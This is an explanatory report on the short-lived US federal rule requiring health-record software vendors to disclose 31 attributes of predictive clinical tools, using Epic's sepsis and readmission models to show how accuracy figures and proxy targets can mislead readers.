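# Mandatory Disclosure for Predictive Clinical Software and What It Shows About AI Transparency

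## Predictive tools in hospital software and how their accuracy is measured

Hospitals in the United States keep patients' records in large software products, many of which include predictive tools. These tools use relationships learned from past data to give a prediction, classification or recommendation that supports a decision. One tool may estimate the chance that a patient on a ward is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Another may estimate the chance that a patient about to go home will return within a month. From January 2025, a federal rule required companies that sell certified record software to give users facts about each predictive tool they supplied, including its purpose, the data behind it and its test results. A second rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes that requirement from late December.

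The US health department called the requirement the first of its kind (HHS, 2023). The requirement's short life raises a question that also matters outside medicine. Does structured disclosure, in which every developer must fill in the same list of items, help people notice that a tool is unreliable or predicts the wrong thing? Or do developers fill in every field without providing anything that could change a reader's decision?

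### Two tools and the people around them

Hospitals want to detect sepsis before its signs are obvious because each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). Epic Systems, which sells medical record software, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018 and a second version in 2022. The second version uses data already in the patient's record, such as age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' assessments and medicines given. Every 15 minutes it computes a score from 0 to 100 for each patient in the emergency department or on a ward, and a score above the hospital's threshold alerts staff. In August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to Epic's own count, reported in *Multicenter Prospective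 Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). More than 100 organisations were still using the first.

A readmission score works more slowly and has a different purpose. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, cuts its payments by up to 3% to hospitals whose patients return too often. Duke Health in North Carolina adopted Epic's readmission model in 2017 to reduce its readmissions, according to *Learning From the Adoption of a Readmission Clinical Decision Support Tool* (2026). The model recalculates each patient's risk every four hours, and staff see the result as a red, yellow or green entry in their patient lists. Gallagher, Zhao and colleagues (2020) report in *Implementation and Continuous Monitoring of an Electronic Health Record Embedded Readmissions Clinical...* that staff estimated they could arrange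 extra help for about a quarter of the people they discharged, so the top quarter of scores became red. Duke therefore based the cut-off on staff capacity, not on the model's accuracy. It then expected doctors to discuss every red patient with a case manager, who might book a follow-up visit within seven days or ask a pharmacist to review the patient's medicines.

Developers, hospitals, clinicians and patients know very different amounts about such a tool. The developer picks the training data and the outcome to predict, and holds the first test results. The hospital decides whether to deploy the tool. Duke considered building its own model or buying one from an outside vendor before choosing Epic's, and weighed quality against cost and ease of installation. Hospitals commonly leave approval and later review to a committee. At Duke, a working group of doctors, case managers, statisticians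 and informatics staff met every quarter to review the score's performance. The clinician sees a number and a colour, usually in the middle of other work. The patient typically sees neither, though the colour may determine whether anyone telephones after discharge. Even a well-staffed hospital can disclose only limited information about a tool it has bought. Gallagher and colleagues could not publish the model's variables or their weights because Epic treats them as proprietary.

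### A voluntary programme that covers nearly every hospital

Federal regulators oversaw these tools by certifying health-record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a division of HHS, has run the certification programme since 2010. (The office was called ASTP/ONC between July 2024 and April 2026.) Certification is voluntary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC)* (2026). Developers who seek it must show that their products meet published criteria. There were 60 criteria before the repeal, according to Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026).

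In practice, a developer with hospital customers can hardly do without certification. The agency that runs Medicare gives health systems a financial incentive to use certified records, and MITRE's *ONC Certification Program* credits that incentive with getting the vast majority of US record systems certified. When HHS announced the disclosure requirement in December 2023, it said that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians used certified software. *Progress on Interoperability and Ongoing Improvements*, by ONC analysts Patel, Richwine and colleagues (2026), puts the 2024 figures at 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians. A condition of this voluntary programme therefore works much like a general rule for hospital record software. The condition binds developers, not hospitals, and Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) notes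 that the disclosure duty applied to tools that developers supplied as part of a certified product.

Certification is the only federal check on many of these tools. The Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices, but many predictive tools in record software never go through that review, partly because the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. Certification did not test the tools' accuracy, and the rule set no minimum performance. It required developers to inform their users and left the judgement to them, so it matters whether those users can understand the figures.

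### What the accuracy figures mean

Developers fit a model to past records, called training data. Epic fitted its readmission model to data from four hospitals. Patients and clinical practices elsewhere may differ, sometimes in ways that no one would think to check. For example, one of the model's variables is whether the patient has ever had an order for an electrocardiogram. Gallagher and colleagues observe that nearly every inpatient at Duke has one, so the variable probably does little to distinguish patients there.

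Reports on a model usually give the area under the curve, or AUC, first. For a sepsis model, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis got a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ordering. Wong and colleagues tested Epic's second sepsis model on 227,091 hospital visits and stays in four health systems. The AUC was 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 0.82 at the University of Michigan, where the model correctly ordered about 82 of every 100 pairs of patients, one with sepsis and one without.

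The AUC depends only on how the scores rank patients, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. Calibration is the match between predicted and actual risk. Of 100 patients with a predicted readmission risk of 20%, about 20 should be readmitted. If only 10 are, the predicted risk is twice the actual risk, but the AUC may still be excellent.

Staff respond to alerts, which the tool sends when a patient's score reaches a set threshold. Three further measures describe the tool's accuracy at a given threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. The table applies the rates Wong and colleagues found at Michigan to 1,000 hospital stays.

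| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 25 | 163 | 188 |
| No alert | 16 | 796 | 812 |
| Total | 41 | 959 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity here is 25 out of 41, or about 0.6, and specificity is 796 out of 959, or 0.83. The positive predictive value is much lower, at 25 out of 188, or about 0.13, so nearly seven of every eight flagged patients do not have sepsis. Because sepsis is uncommon, even a modest error rate among the 959 patients without it produces far more false alerts than true ones. The positive predictive value at one hospital is also a poor guide to its value at another. At MetroHealth, only 18 stays in 1,000 involved sepsis. With Michigan's sensitivity and specificity, about 6% of alerts there would have been right. The actual figure was 20%, because specificity at MetroHealth reached 0.96.

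Alert thresholds also transfer poorly between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37.

Accuracy figures also depend on what the analyst counts. The AUC of 0.82 at Michigan treats each stay as one case. When Wong and colleagues instead judged every score by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the AUC fell to 0.75 and the positive predictive value fell from 0.13 to 0.02, although the model and patients were the same. The test also excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases because the researchers followed Epic's advice not to rely on scores from the first hour if no blood count has come back. A reader who sees the headline number without these choices could easily misunderstand what it measures.

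Where the test took place matters just as much. In external validation, researchers apply a finished model, with its weights unchanged, to patients from places or periods outside the training data. *External validation of EPIC's Risk of Unplanned Readmission model* describes how Lucerne Cantonal Hospital did this with Epic's readmission model before it planned to use the score routinely. Results can vary widely, and external AUCs for Epic's first sepsis model ranged from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). In local validation, a hospital tests a model on its own patients. Duke's local validation gave AUCs between 0.716 and 0.760 across its three hospitals, but below 0.70 at all three for general medicine patients, whose doctors and case managers were using the score.

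Any of these results can become outdated, because a model's performance can change as patients, practice or data recording change. This is called drift. For example, a model's AUC might fall from 0.80 in its first year to 0.70 after the hospital switches to a new laboratory test, even though nobody has changed the model. Duke monitored for drift and found little, with the AUC varying by less than 7% over two years. Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues warn that they may prompt doctors to order more cultures and antibiotics, and researchers use those orders to identify sepsis cases.

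### Unreliable models and wrongly aimed models

Every measure above compares a model's output with a recorded outcome and assumes that outcome is the right one to predict. These measures can detect an unreliable model, which predicts its target badly, but not a wrongly aimed model, which predicts the wrong target and may do so very well. A model is usually wrongly aimed because its target is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about.

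Epic's first sepsis model is the standard example of unreliability. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) put its AUC at 0.63 over 38,455 hospitalisations, far below what Epic had reported. The gap was partly due to different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, a definition the researchers considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. The two AUCs can both be correct, because a model can predict billing codes well but the illness itself poorly.

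The choice of inputs can cause a related problem. The first model used antibiotics as a predictor, which Wong and colleagues list among the likely reasons it performed poorly. A doctor who orders antibiotics generally suspects an infection already, so the staff learn nothing new from a score that rises afterwards.

Epic trained the second version on Sepsis-3, a consensus clinical definition that is a better target but still a proxy. When Wong and colleagues applied the definition, they counted a case only if the patient eventually received cultures and antibiotics. Sepsis that no one recognised or treated does not appear as sepsis in their data, so a model could miss every such patient without lowering its measured accuracy.

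The problem is plainer in readmission scores. Duke's model predicts any unplanned return, while a case manager wants to find the patients whom a phone call or follow-up visit would keep at home. Gallagher and colleagues cite an estimate that about 27% of readmissions are preventable. If that is right, even a flawless model would mostly flag patients whose return nobody could have prevented, and its AUC of 1 would not reflect this. Readers can spot an unreliable model from honest test results on comparable patients, but to spot one that predicts the wrong outcome, they need to know exactly what it predicts and compare that with its intended use, meaning the purpose, patients, users and setting the developer specifies.

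### The rules from 2012 to 2026

Federal disclosure rules for decision support are older than the current interest in AI. In 2012 ONC adopted a criterion requiring certified products to let users see the bibliographic citation behind a decision-support prompt. In April 2023 it proposed much fuller disclosure for predictive tools, which it called "predictive decision support interventions". HHS announced the final version that December, and ONC (2024) published it on 9 January 2024 as part of a regulation known as HTI-1, the 2024 rule. When compliance began in January 2025, developers had to make 31 "source attributes", or items of information about a tool, available to users and apply risk management to the tools they supplied, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). On 29 December 2025, ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025)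 proposed the repeal as part of a wider programme of deregulation. The final regulation, HTI-5 or the 2026 repeal, appeared on 28 October 2026, and its main provisions take effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office.

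## What the rule required developers to disclose

The disclosure duty was a single criterion in the certification programme, 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11), reproduced in ONC's *Decision support interventions*. It replaced an older criterion for decision support. Developers had until 31 December 2024 to update their products and deliver them to customers. After that date, a record system without the update no longer met the programme's definition of a basic health record, so companies that sold complete systems had little choice but to comply. In a May 2024 certification guide, ONC (2024) explained that the disclosed information should help users judge whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe.

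### Which tools counted as predictive

The rule defined a tool as predictive if it supported decision-making, used an algorithm or model that derived relationships from training data, and produced a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis.

The condition about training data excluded many familiar calculations. A body mass index calculator did not count as a predictive tool because its formula, weight divided by height squared, was not derived from patient records. The SOFA index, a score for organ failure, did not count either because experts agreed on its rules. LACE+, a published readmission score, did count because researchers fitted it to data on past patients. Complexity did not matter, so a short regression equation qualified as readily as a neural network.

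ASTP/ONC gave further examples in the preamble, the explanation published with the 2024 rule. Models that look for tumours in images would probably count, as would models that highlight the order a doctor is most likely to place. Language models that draft clinical notes would probably count too, because they learn from large bodies of text and support a decision about what to document. Software that only makes a scanned page searchable would not count, because it supports no decision. The office also excluded unsupervised models, which group similar records without learning from known outcomes. Without those outcomes, nobody can work out how often such a model is right, and many of the required entries would have been empty.

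The definition also covered non-clinical and low-risk uses. It included, for example, models that predict which patients will miss their appointments, because ONC reasoned that even a low-risk tool can affect the care of millions of people. Software that the Food and Drug Administration had already authorised as a medical device was not exempt. ONC later clarified that each developer had to decide whether its own tool met the definition, and that ONC would not assess particular products.

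### The "supplied by" test

A developer had to fill in the entries only for predictive tools that it supplied as part of its certified product. ASTP/ONC interpreted "supplied" to mean that the developer had explicitly offered the tool to its customers and accepted responsibility for it, regardless of who had built it. The simplest case is a sepsis model that a health-record company built and sold inside its own software. A company that included LACE+ in its product also had to describe that score, even though academics had devised it. The same applied to another firm's language model if the health-record company offered it as part of its product. Tools built by a subsidiary counted as the parent company's own.

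Hospitals that built their own models and companies that sold models directly to hospitals had no duty to describe them, even if the models drew data from the certified software and displayed their scores there. A nurse might therefore see two risk scores on one screen, one described by 31 entries and the other by none, because the duty depended on who supplied the tool, not on its clinical importance. The duty also excluded laboratory results produced with a predictive model, unless the health-record company supplied that model.

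Certified software did have to provide empty fields for these other tools, so that a hospital could record what it knew about a model it had built or bought, but nobody had to fill them in. The office expected competition to get the fields filled in, and compared hospitals to used-car buyers, who prefer a car with a complete history report.

### The 31 attributes

The source attributes for predictive tools fell into nine categories. Developers could mark some entries as unavailable, as the last column shows.

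| Category | What the developer had to state | Entries it could mark unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Details and output (4) | Developer's name and contact details; who funded the technical implementation; the value the tool produces; the type of output, such as a prediction or recommendation | None |
| 2. Purpose (4) | Intended use; intended patients; intended users; intended role in the decision, for example to inform or replace clinical management | None |
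| 3. Cautioned out-of-scope use (2) | Tasks, situations or populations for which the developer advises against the tool; known risks, limitations, and inappropriate settings or uses | None |
| 4. Development and inputs (4) | Criteria for including and excluding training data; use of nine listed kinds of personal data as inputs; how well the training data represent demographic groups; relevance of the training data to the intended setting | None |
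| 5. Fairness in development (2) | Approach to making the output fair; approaches to managing, reducing or eliminating bias | None |
| 6. External validation process (4) | Source or setting of the external data; who ran the test; how well those data represent demographic groups; how the test worked | All four |
| 7. Quantitative measures (5) | Validity and fairness in test data from the same source as the training data; validity and fairness in data from elsewhere; references to studies of the tool's effect on outcomes such as deaths or length of stay | Three: both results from elsewhere, and the outcome studies |
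| 8. Ongoing maintenance (4) | How, and how often, someone monitors validity; validity in local data; how, and how often, someone monitors fairness; fairness in local data | Two: both local results |
| 9. Updates (2) | How, and how often, the developer updates the tool; how often it corrects performance after finding problems | Both |

Developers therefore had to complete 20 entries and could leave 11 blank, provided the software indicated that the information was missing. The 20 included validity and fairness in data from the same source as the training data. A developer could hardly report those results without testing the model, so the rule indirectly required an internal test, but it did not require an external one.

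A developer could mark a result as unavailable only while it did not have that result. If it learned that a hospital using the tool had tested it for fairness, for example, it had to add the result, but it had nothing to add if the hospital told nobody about the test.

Developers that supplied published models had more latitude. A company offering LACE+, for example, might not have access to the original training data. ASTP/ONC allowed it to state that the demographic make-up of those data, and the results of tests on data from the same source, were unavailable and could not be recreated. The other entries in category 7 were optional, so a company could in principle supply such a model without any performance figures. ASTP/ONC encouraged organisations to run external tests of these models themselves.

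Developers who did give figures could choose which ones. ONC required no particular measure of validity or fairness and set no baseline for the written descriptions. One company could report an AUC and another the sensitivity at a threshold it chose. ONC preferred to let professional societies and industry work out which measures suited each use.

Category 4 required less detail about inputs than its title suggests, covering only nine kinds of data: race, ethnicity, language, sexual orientation, gender identity, sex, date of birth, social determinants of health such as food insecurity, and health status assessments such as disability status. (Citing Executive Order 14168, ONC later stopped requiring certified products to support data on sexual orientation and gender identity.) Medicines, diagnoses and laboratory orders were not on the list, so Category 4 would not have required Epic to disclose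 that its first sepsis model used antibiotics as a predictor.

The entry on output had a similar weakness, which was more serious for anyone trying to spot a model that predicted the wrong thing. Developers had to describe the value that a tool produced, and the office gave the example of the likelihood that a recently discharged patient would be readmitted. But in response to companies worried about their trade secrets, ASTP/ONC wrote that the attributes were not meant to include detailed specifics of how developers defined their output variables. A developer that identified sepsis cases from billing codes, as Epic did for its first sepsis model, could probably have met the rule by writing "risk of sepsis" without mentioning the codes.

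Developers had a much shorter list of 13 attributes to disclose for tools that follow fixed rules, which the regulation called evidence-based. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) gives the example of a prompt for a follow-up appointment within 12 weeks, based on the recommendations of a national task force on preventive care. For such a prompt, the developer had to cite the research or guideline, identify who developed and funded the prompt, and give release and revision dates. The other nine attributes covered the same kinds of personal data as category 4. The developer had to say which of these the prompt used, but did not have to explain how it used them.

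The list of required disclosures for evidence-based tools did not include test results. This omission is easier to defend for a guideline-based prompt than for a learned model, since a doctor can read the guideline and disagree with it. However, certified software had to let clinicians give feedback on evidence-based prompts and let the hospital export a record of that feedback, including what the clinician did in response. The rule did not require this for predictive tools, although a record of how often staff overrode a sepsis alert would have helped reveal problems.

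### Who could read and change the entries

The software had to make the entries available to "a limited set of identified users". Each hospital chose these users and could include every doctor and nurse, or only the staff who decide which software to buy. Developers had to write the entries in plain language, meaning language that the intended readers could readily understand and use. The rule did not set a layout or a place on the screen, or require the entries to appear alongside an alert. ASTP/ONC mentioned "model cards" and "nutrition labels" as formats that others were developing, but chose none because it saw no consensus.

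The office stated that the rule did not require anyone to review the entries. It did call reviewing them for signs of discrimination good practice, since a hospital that relies on a discriminatory tool may break civil rights law.

The entries were not public either. A researcher, a journalist or a hospital choosing between two suppliers had no right under the rule to see them. The office wanted experience with the narrower duty before considering wider publication. It noted that customers, such as hospitals, were free to discuss the entries publicly. Patients might also get some information through their legal right to see their own health records, which, according to the preamble, could include information about a predictive tool used in a decision about their care.

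Hospital staff with the right permissions could also edit any entry or add new ones, mainly to support local validation. In an example in the guide, a hospital retests a tool after three months of use without the developer knowing, and can then replace the old figure itself. ONC did not hold developers responsible for the accuracy of entries that users had changed. Developers could keep their original text visible beside the edited version but did not have to, so a reader might not know whether the developer or the hospital had written an entry.

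### Intervention risk management

Developers also had to manage the risks of every predictive tool they supplied. The rule divided this work into analysis, mitigation and governance.

In the analysis, the developer had to examine possible harms related to eight characteristics: validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy. The list came from a voluntary AI risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. For a readmission score, the developer might check whether predictions match what happens (validity), whether they stay accurate when a hospital changes how it records diagnoses (robustness), and whether nurses understand what a red entry means (intelligibility). ONC suggested estimating how likely and how serious each harm would be, and who would suffer it.

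Mitigation meant reducing the risks found. The guide's suggestions included ranking risks by importance, controlling changes to the model, and having a way to deactivate a tool that people were using for an unintended purpose. Governance meant having policies and controls, including ones for how the developer acquired, managed and used data. The guide encouraged developers to set out who was responsible for what and how problems would reach senior management.

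Developers could choose any framework, examine one tool more rigorously than another, and decide how much detail to publish. If they supplied another company's tool, they did not have to review that company's risk documents.

Each developer had to publish a summary of its risk management at a web link that anyone could open without registering or meeting other conditions. The summary could leave out code, model tuning and how the developer had selected its variables. The developer kept the full analysis, because the office had dropped a proposal that would have let it request the detailed documents. The public could therefore read about a company's general approach to risk but not the facts about a particular tool. Selected hospital staff could read those facts, but the rule gave them no right to see the full risk analysis.

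From 1 January 2025, developers had to review the attributes, the risk practices and the public summary on a continuing basis and update them "as necessary", though the final text set no fixed interval. ASTP/ONC justified the duty by citing drift, which can make a once-accurate entry misleading.

### What certification checked

Independent certification bodies, which ONC authorises, issue the certificates. For most of this criterion, they relied on the developer's attestation that its product met the requirements. ONC noted in May 2024 that the criterion had no test tool, test procedure or testing requirement. A certification body could ask for documents to support the attestation. It had to review the public risk summary before issuing a certificate, and then post the summary on the federal list of certified products.

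Developers did have to test the software that held the entries. They had to apply user-centred design to the new functions, such as the one for editing attributes, and include them in usability tests, although they could reuse much of their testing for the older criterion. ONC also lists real-world testing among the criterion's requirements. These requirements covered how the software worked, not whether the text developers entered was correct.

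The certification process did not require anyone to check an entry against the evidence for it. A certification body did not have to request the data behind an AUC, repeat the analysis, or ask a nurse whether a description helped. A developer that knowingly entered a false figure would presumably have breached its duty to keep the information complete and up to date, but the certification body relied on the developer's own statement that it had met that duty. Certification established only that the fields existed and that the developer vouched for their contents.

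### An invented example: one readmission score described twice

The table shows how two invented companies fill in five of the 31 attributes for the same readmission score. Only the first company has tested the score at other hospitals. All the figures in the table are also invented.

| Attribute | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Value the tool produces | Chance of any unplanned return to hospital within 30 days of discharge, from 0 to 100%. Does not separate preventable returns from others. | A readmission risk score from 0 to 100. |
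| Intended use | Choosing which adults from general medical wards get a phone call within two days of going home. Not for deciding when to discharge. | Supports care teams in discharge planning. |
| Relevance of training data to the intended setting | Stays from 2017 to 2019 at four city teaching hospitals. No rural hospitals. | Training data came from hospital inpatients and are relevant to inpatient care. |
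| Validity in data from the same source | 20,000 stays, of which 14% led to a return. AUC 0.74. The top quarter of scores includes half of all returning patients, and 28% of patients in that quarter return. | 86% accurate in testing. |
| Validity in data from elsewhere | AUC 0.66 at two community hospitals, where predicted risks were about a third too high. | Not available for review. |

Both sets of entries would pass. Each company has written something in plain language in every required field, and the second may mark the external result as unavailable because it has none. An official could argue that the second company's descriptions are not "complete", but the argument would be weak because there is no minimum standard for a description.

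A reader of the second version would easily notice that the external result is missing, and could ask the company about it or run a local test. A reader who expects dates and types of hospital would also notice that the sentence about training data lacks detail. A manager at a rural hospital would learn from the first version that the score might not suit its patients, but would find no particular reason to worry in the second.

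The first two rows matter for judging whether the score predicts the right outcome. A case manager can see from the first company's entries that the score covers every unplanned return, not just those that a phone call could prevent. The second company's entries omit which returns count and within what period, so a reader could easily mistake the score for a prediction of preventable readmissions.

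The accuracy figure is the hardest to recognize as misleading because it looks like evidence. In the test data, 86% of stays did not lead to a return, so a score that never flagged anyone would also be 86% accurate. The first company's cut-off correctly classifies 1,400 of the 5,000 stays it flags and 13,600 of the 15,000 it does not, so its accuracy is only 75%, even though it is the more useful setting. The second company could truthfully report 86% by choosing a cut-off so high that the score flagged almost nobody. Readers would need to know how many patients return to notice the problem, and the second company does not disclose that number.

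Hospital staff would normally see only one of these versions. Even the better version would not protect them from a false entry. If the first company had written 0.84 instead of 0.74, its description would have looked more impressive, and a hospital would have had no reason to doubt the figure unless it tested the score on its own patients.

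## How the list of disclosures was drawn up, contested and narrowed

The 2024 rule, like ONC's 2012 citation requirement, gave users information that the office had not checked. In 2012 the office wrote that it aimed to let users judge the evidence for a prompt, not to judge it for them. It considered even a missing citation useful, because a doctor might then give the advice less weight. In April 2023 ONC (later renamed ASTP/ONC) extended this reasoning to software that learns from data. A week later Steven Lane, introducing the subject to the office's advisory task force, called it "really a new domain for the ONC to be making rules about", according to ONC's *HTI-1 Proposed Rule Task Force 2023 Meeting Transcript* (2023).

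### Where the list came from

Several of the attributes go back to model cards, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card is a short document that accompanies a trained model and gives its intended use and test results, with separate results for different groups of people. Sendak and colleagues brought a similar idea into hospitals in 2020 with the "Model Facts" label, a one-page guide to how and when clinicians should use a model's output, and when they should not.

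ASTP/ONC cited both papers for its attribute on uses that a developer cautions against. It also cited Sendak and colleagues for an example of how a tool could mislead its users. Suppose a model learns to predict death from records in which some very ill patients survived because staff sent them to intensive care in time. The model may then give similar patients a low risk, and a hospital that used the score to decide who needs intensive care could turn away the people who need it most. A plain statement that the model is only for decisions made after triage would warn against this use.

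Researchers had also published many guidelines on what to report about a prediction model, and the office reviewed fourteen of them. It favoured items that appeared in many of the guidelines, that both technical staff and users could interpret, that could reveal bias, or that helped show whether a model would work outside the place where it was built. But the guidelines were voluntary, and the office cited research showing that developers of widely used models often ignored them.

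The office's case for compulsory disclosure came from economics. George Akerlof had shown how a market for used cars can fail when sellers know which cars are faulty and buyers do not. Buyers will not pay extra for a good car they cannot recognise, so the owners of good cars stop selling. The office expected the same to happen with predictive tools. A developer that paid for careful testing would struggle to convince hospitals that its model was better, and might eventually leave the market.

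The office wanted users to judge whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe, and it defined each word. A fair tool does not favour or disadvantage people because of their characteristics. An appropriate tool suits the patients and setting in which a hospital uses it. A valid tool predicts its target accurately in data from the developer's original source and from elsewhere. An effective tool has shown a benefit in practice, and a safe tool has no unacceptable risks and probably does more good than harm.

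These definitions were more demanding than the disclosures. Results from elsewhere and studies of patient outcomes were optional in both the proposal and the final rule, so a developer could complete every required entry without showing that its tool was valid or effective as the office defined those terms. The office accepted this because it did not want to bar untested models. It expected that visibly missing results would warn users and push developers to run the tests.

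For the risk-management duties, the office drew on guidance that US banking regulators issued in 2011 about the models banks use, and on the risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The banking guidance treats errors in a model and the misuse of a sound model as separate sources of harm. Health care had no comparable industry-wide norms, so the office proposed general duties and let each developer choose its methods.

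### Whose tools the duty covered

The final rule kept the main idea of the proposal but covered far fewer tools.

| | April 2023 proposal | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a predictive tool | Learns from "training or example data"; open-ended list of outputs | Learns from training data; closed list of outputs |
| Attestation | Developer states whether its software runs or connects to predictive tools | None |
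| Tools covered | All that run in the certified software or connect to it | Those the developer supplies as part of its product |
| Attributes | 14 new ones, plus seven shared with rule-based prompts | 31 |
| Readers | Users of the software | A limited set of users chosen by the hospital |
| Electronic feedback from users | All decision support | Only prompts that follow fixed rules |
| Risk records | Public summary, and detailed records for ONC on request | Public summary |
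| Review | Risk documents, every year | Attributes and risk documents, with updates "as necessary" |
| Deadline | 31 December 2024 | 31 December 2024 |

Under the proposal, each developer would have stated whether its software "enables or interfaces with" predictive tools. Software enabled a tool if it ran the tool's calculation, even if a hospital or another company had written the tool. It interfaced with a tool that ran elsewhere if it launched the tool or showed its results. A health-record company would therefore have had duties for a hospital's own sepsis model if the company's software showed the score.

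Health-record companies objected that they would have to answer for tools other people had made. Michael Blackman, chief medical officer of the software company Greenway Health, spoke for their trade group, the EHR Association. He called the proposal "overly broad" and said that many customers built their own decision support or got it from third parties (Healthcare IT News, *EHRA takes issue with HTI-1's burdens, competing requirements*). Another representative of the association, Buitendijk, accepted the need for transparency but wanted whoever created a tool to bear more of the duty (Healthcare Innovation, *Q&A EHR Association Leaders on HTI-1 Response*).

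The objection was weaker for disclosure than for risk management. The proposal would have let a health-record company mark any attribute of an outside tool as unavailable, as long as the software clearly showed that the information was missing. But the company would also have had to analyse and reduce the risks of every such tool, including ones whose code and test data it had never seen, which few companies could have done properly.

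ONC responded by limiting both duties to tools that the developer supplied. This made the risk management rule workable, but it also meant that clinicians lost useful information. Those using a model that their hospital had built or bought separately would no longer get a clear notice that its test results were missing. ONC could have kept that notice while dropping the risk management duties for outside tools. It also did not adopt Buitendijk's suggestion to put a duty on the creators of those tools, and its certification programme gave it no direct authority over companies that did not seek certification.

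Some commenters doubted that ONC had the legal power to make such a rule, particularly for uncertified software that merely connected to a certified product. ONC replied that Congress had included decision support in its definition of an electronic health record and had expected certification to change with technology. It added that the final requirements focused on certified developers and the products they submitted. This narrower scope probably made the rule easier to defend.

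Dropping the attestation meant that more products needed the basic functions for predictive tools, even though fewer tools needed a description. Under the proposal, a developer could have answered "no" and avoided the requirements for predictive tools altogether. A developer whose software supported such tools could also have answered "no" if the tools used only data outside a standard federal data set. The final rule required all software certified to the criterion to let selected users switch on predictive tools, though no developer had to supply one.

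The definition changed little. The proposal covered technology "intended to support" decision-making. DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) quotes the final wording, which covers technology that "supports decision-making" and omits both "example data" and the phrase that left the list of outputs open. Blackman had asked for a narrower definition, but the office gave developers relief mainly by changing who had to describe a tool.

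### From 14 attributes to 31

Most of the increase from 14 new attributes to 31 came from splitting entries. The proposal had a single attribute for intended use, and ASTP/ONC asked commenters whether to divide it. The final list has separate entries for the use, the patients, the users and the tool's role in a decision. The description of external validation also became four entries. Matched this way, the 14 proposed attributes account for 28 of the final 31. The other three cover the developer, the funder and the use of personal data, which the proposal had included among the attributes shared with rule-based prompts.

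Splitting the entries probably helped readers notice omissions. In one large entry, a developer can describe a tool's purpose without saying which patients it suits. That omission is easier to notice when a separate entry headed "intended patients" is empty or vague.

However, some of the proposed content had no separate entry in the final list. The office had wanted the description of training data to include the number of patients and the extent of missing values, but no final entry requires either. The proposal would have required a citation and release and revision dates for all decision support, but the final list kept them only for rule-based prompts. The proposed description of intended use also covered the model's logic, including the exact question it was supposed to answer. The office had considered making this a separate attribute but did not, although the information would have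 helped a reader compare what a model predicted with what the hospital wanted to know.

The office had considered several other attributes that did not make the final list. One was a list of the data used in the model, which would have revealed that Epic's first sepsis model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Others were calibration, an explanation of how the developer chose the cut-off for "high risk", and confidence intervals, which would have let readers distinguish a precise result from one based on few patients. Developers could still report some of this voluntarily under the final rule's general entries on validity.

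Overlap with device regulation also affected the list. The office consulted the Food and Drug Administration while drafting it and considered an attribute stating whether a tool met the legal definition of a medical device, but did not make this a required entry. The information would have been easy to provide and useful to hospitals, because the final rule covered both authorised devices and tools that no one at the FDA had reviewed.

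### Trade secrets and the outcome a model predicts

ASTP/ONC tried to settle the question of trade secrets in the proposal, before anyone commented. It wrote that developers would not have to disclose code, statistical processes or the algorithms behind a prediction, but would have to describe the training data, the proper use of the tool and its performance. This was a reasonable boundary, because a hospital can decide whether a model suits its patients without being able to rebuild it.

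In the same document, the office gives its clearest explanation of why users need to know what a model predicts. It describes a widely used algorithm that was meant to find patients with high health needs but predicted their health care costs instead. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on White patients with similar illnesses, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores. Hospitals that used the scores to decide whom to offer preventive services may have passed over many Black patients. The office concluded that users should know the "label", meaning the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. It gave the example of readmission for heart failure within 30 days of discharge.

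The office undercut this reasoning when it later told developers that they need not detail how they had defined their outputs. Of all the changes, this one most reduced a reader's chance of spotting a model trained to predict the wrong thing. A hospital that learns that a sepsis model was trained on billing codes, for example, has good reason to run its own test. The change also protected little of commercial value, because a competitor with the same information would still lack the model's data, variables and weights.

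### Cluttered screens, cost and the deadline

A list of 31 attributes could easily overwhelm a nurse responding to an alert. ASTP/ONC had anticipated this and proposed that users be able to reach the attributes through a link or a further screen, without the software showing them automatically. It encouraged developers to put the attributes users needed most at the top. It had also heard from people in the field that clinicians often could not get this information at the point of care.

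The final rule reduced clutter further by guaranteeing access only to the users each hospital selected. That suits a committee that approves tools and has time to read test results, but it could leave out the doctors and nurses who receive the alerts. They gained little from the restriction, because the proposal had already let them choose whether to read the disclosures.

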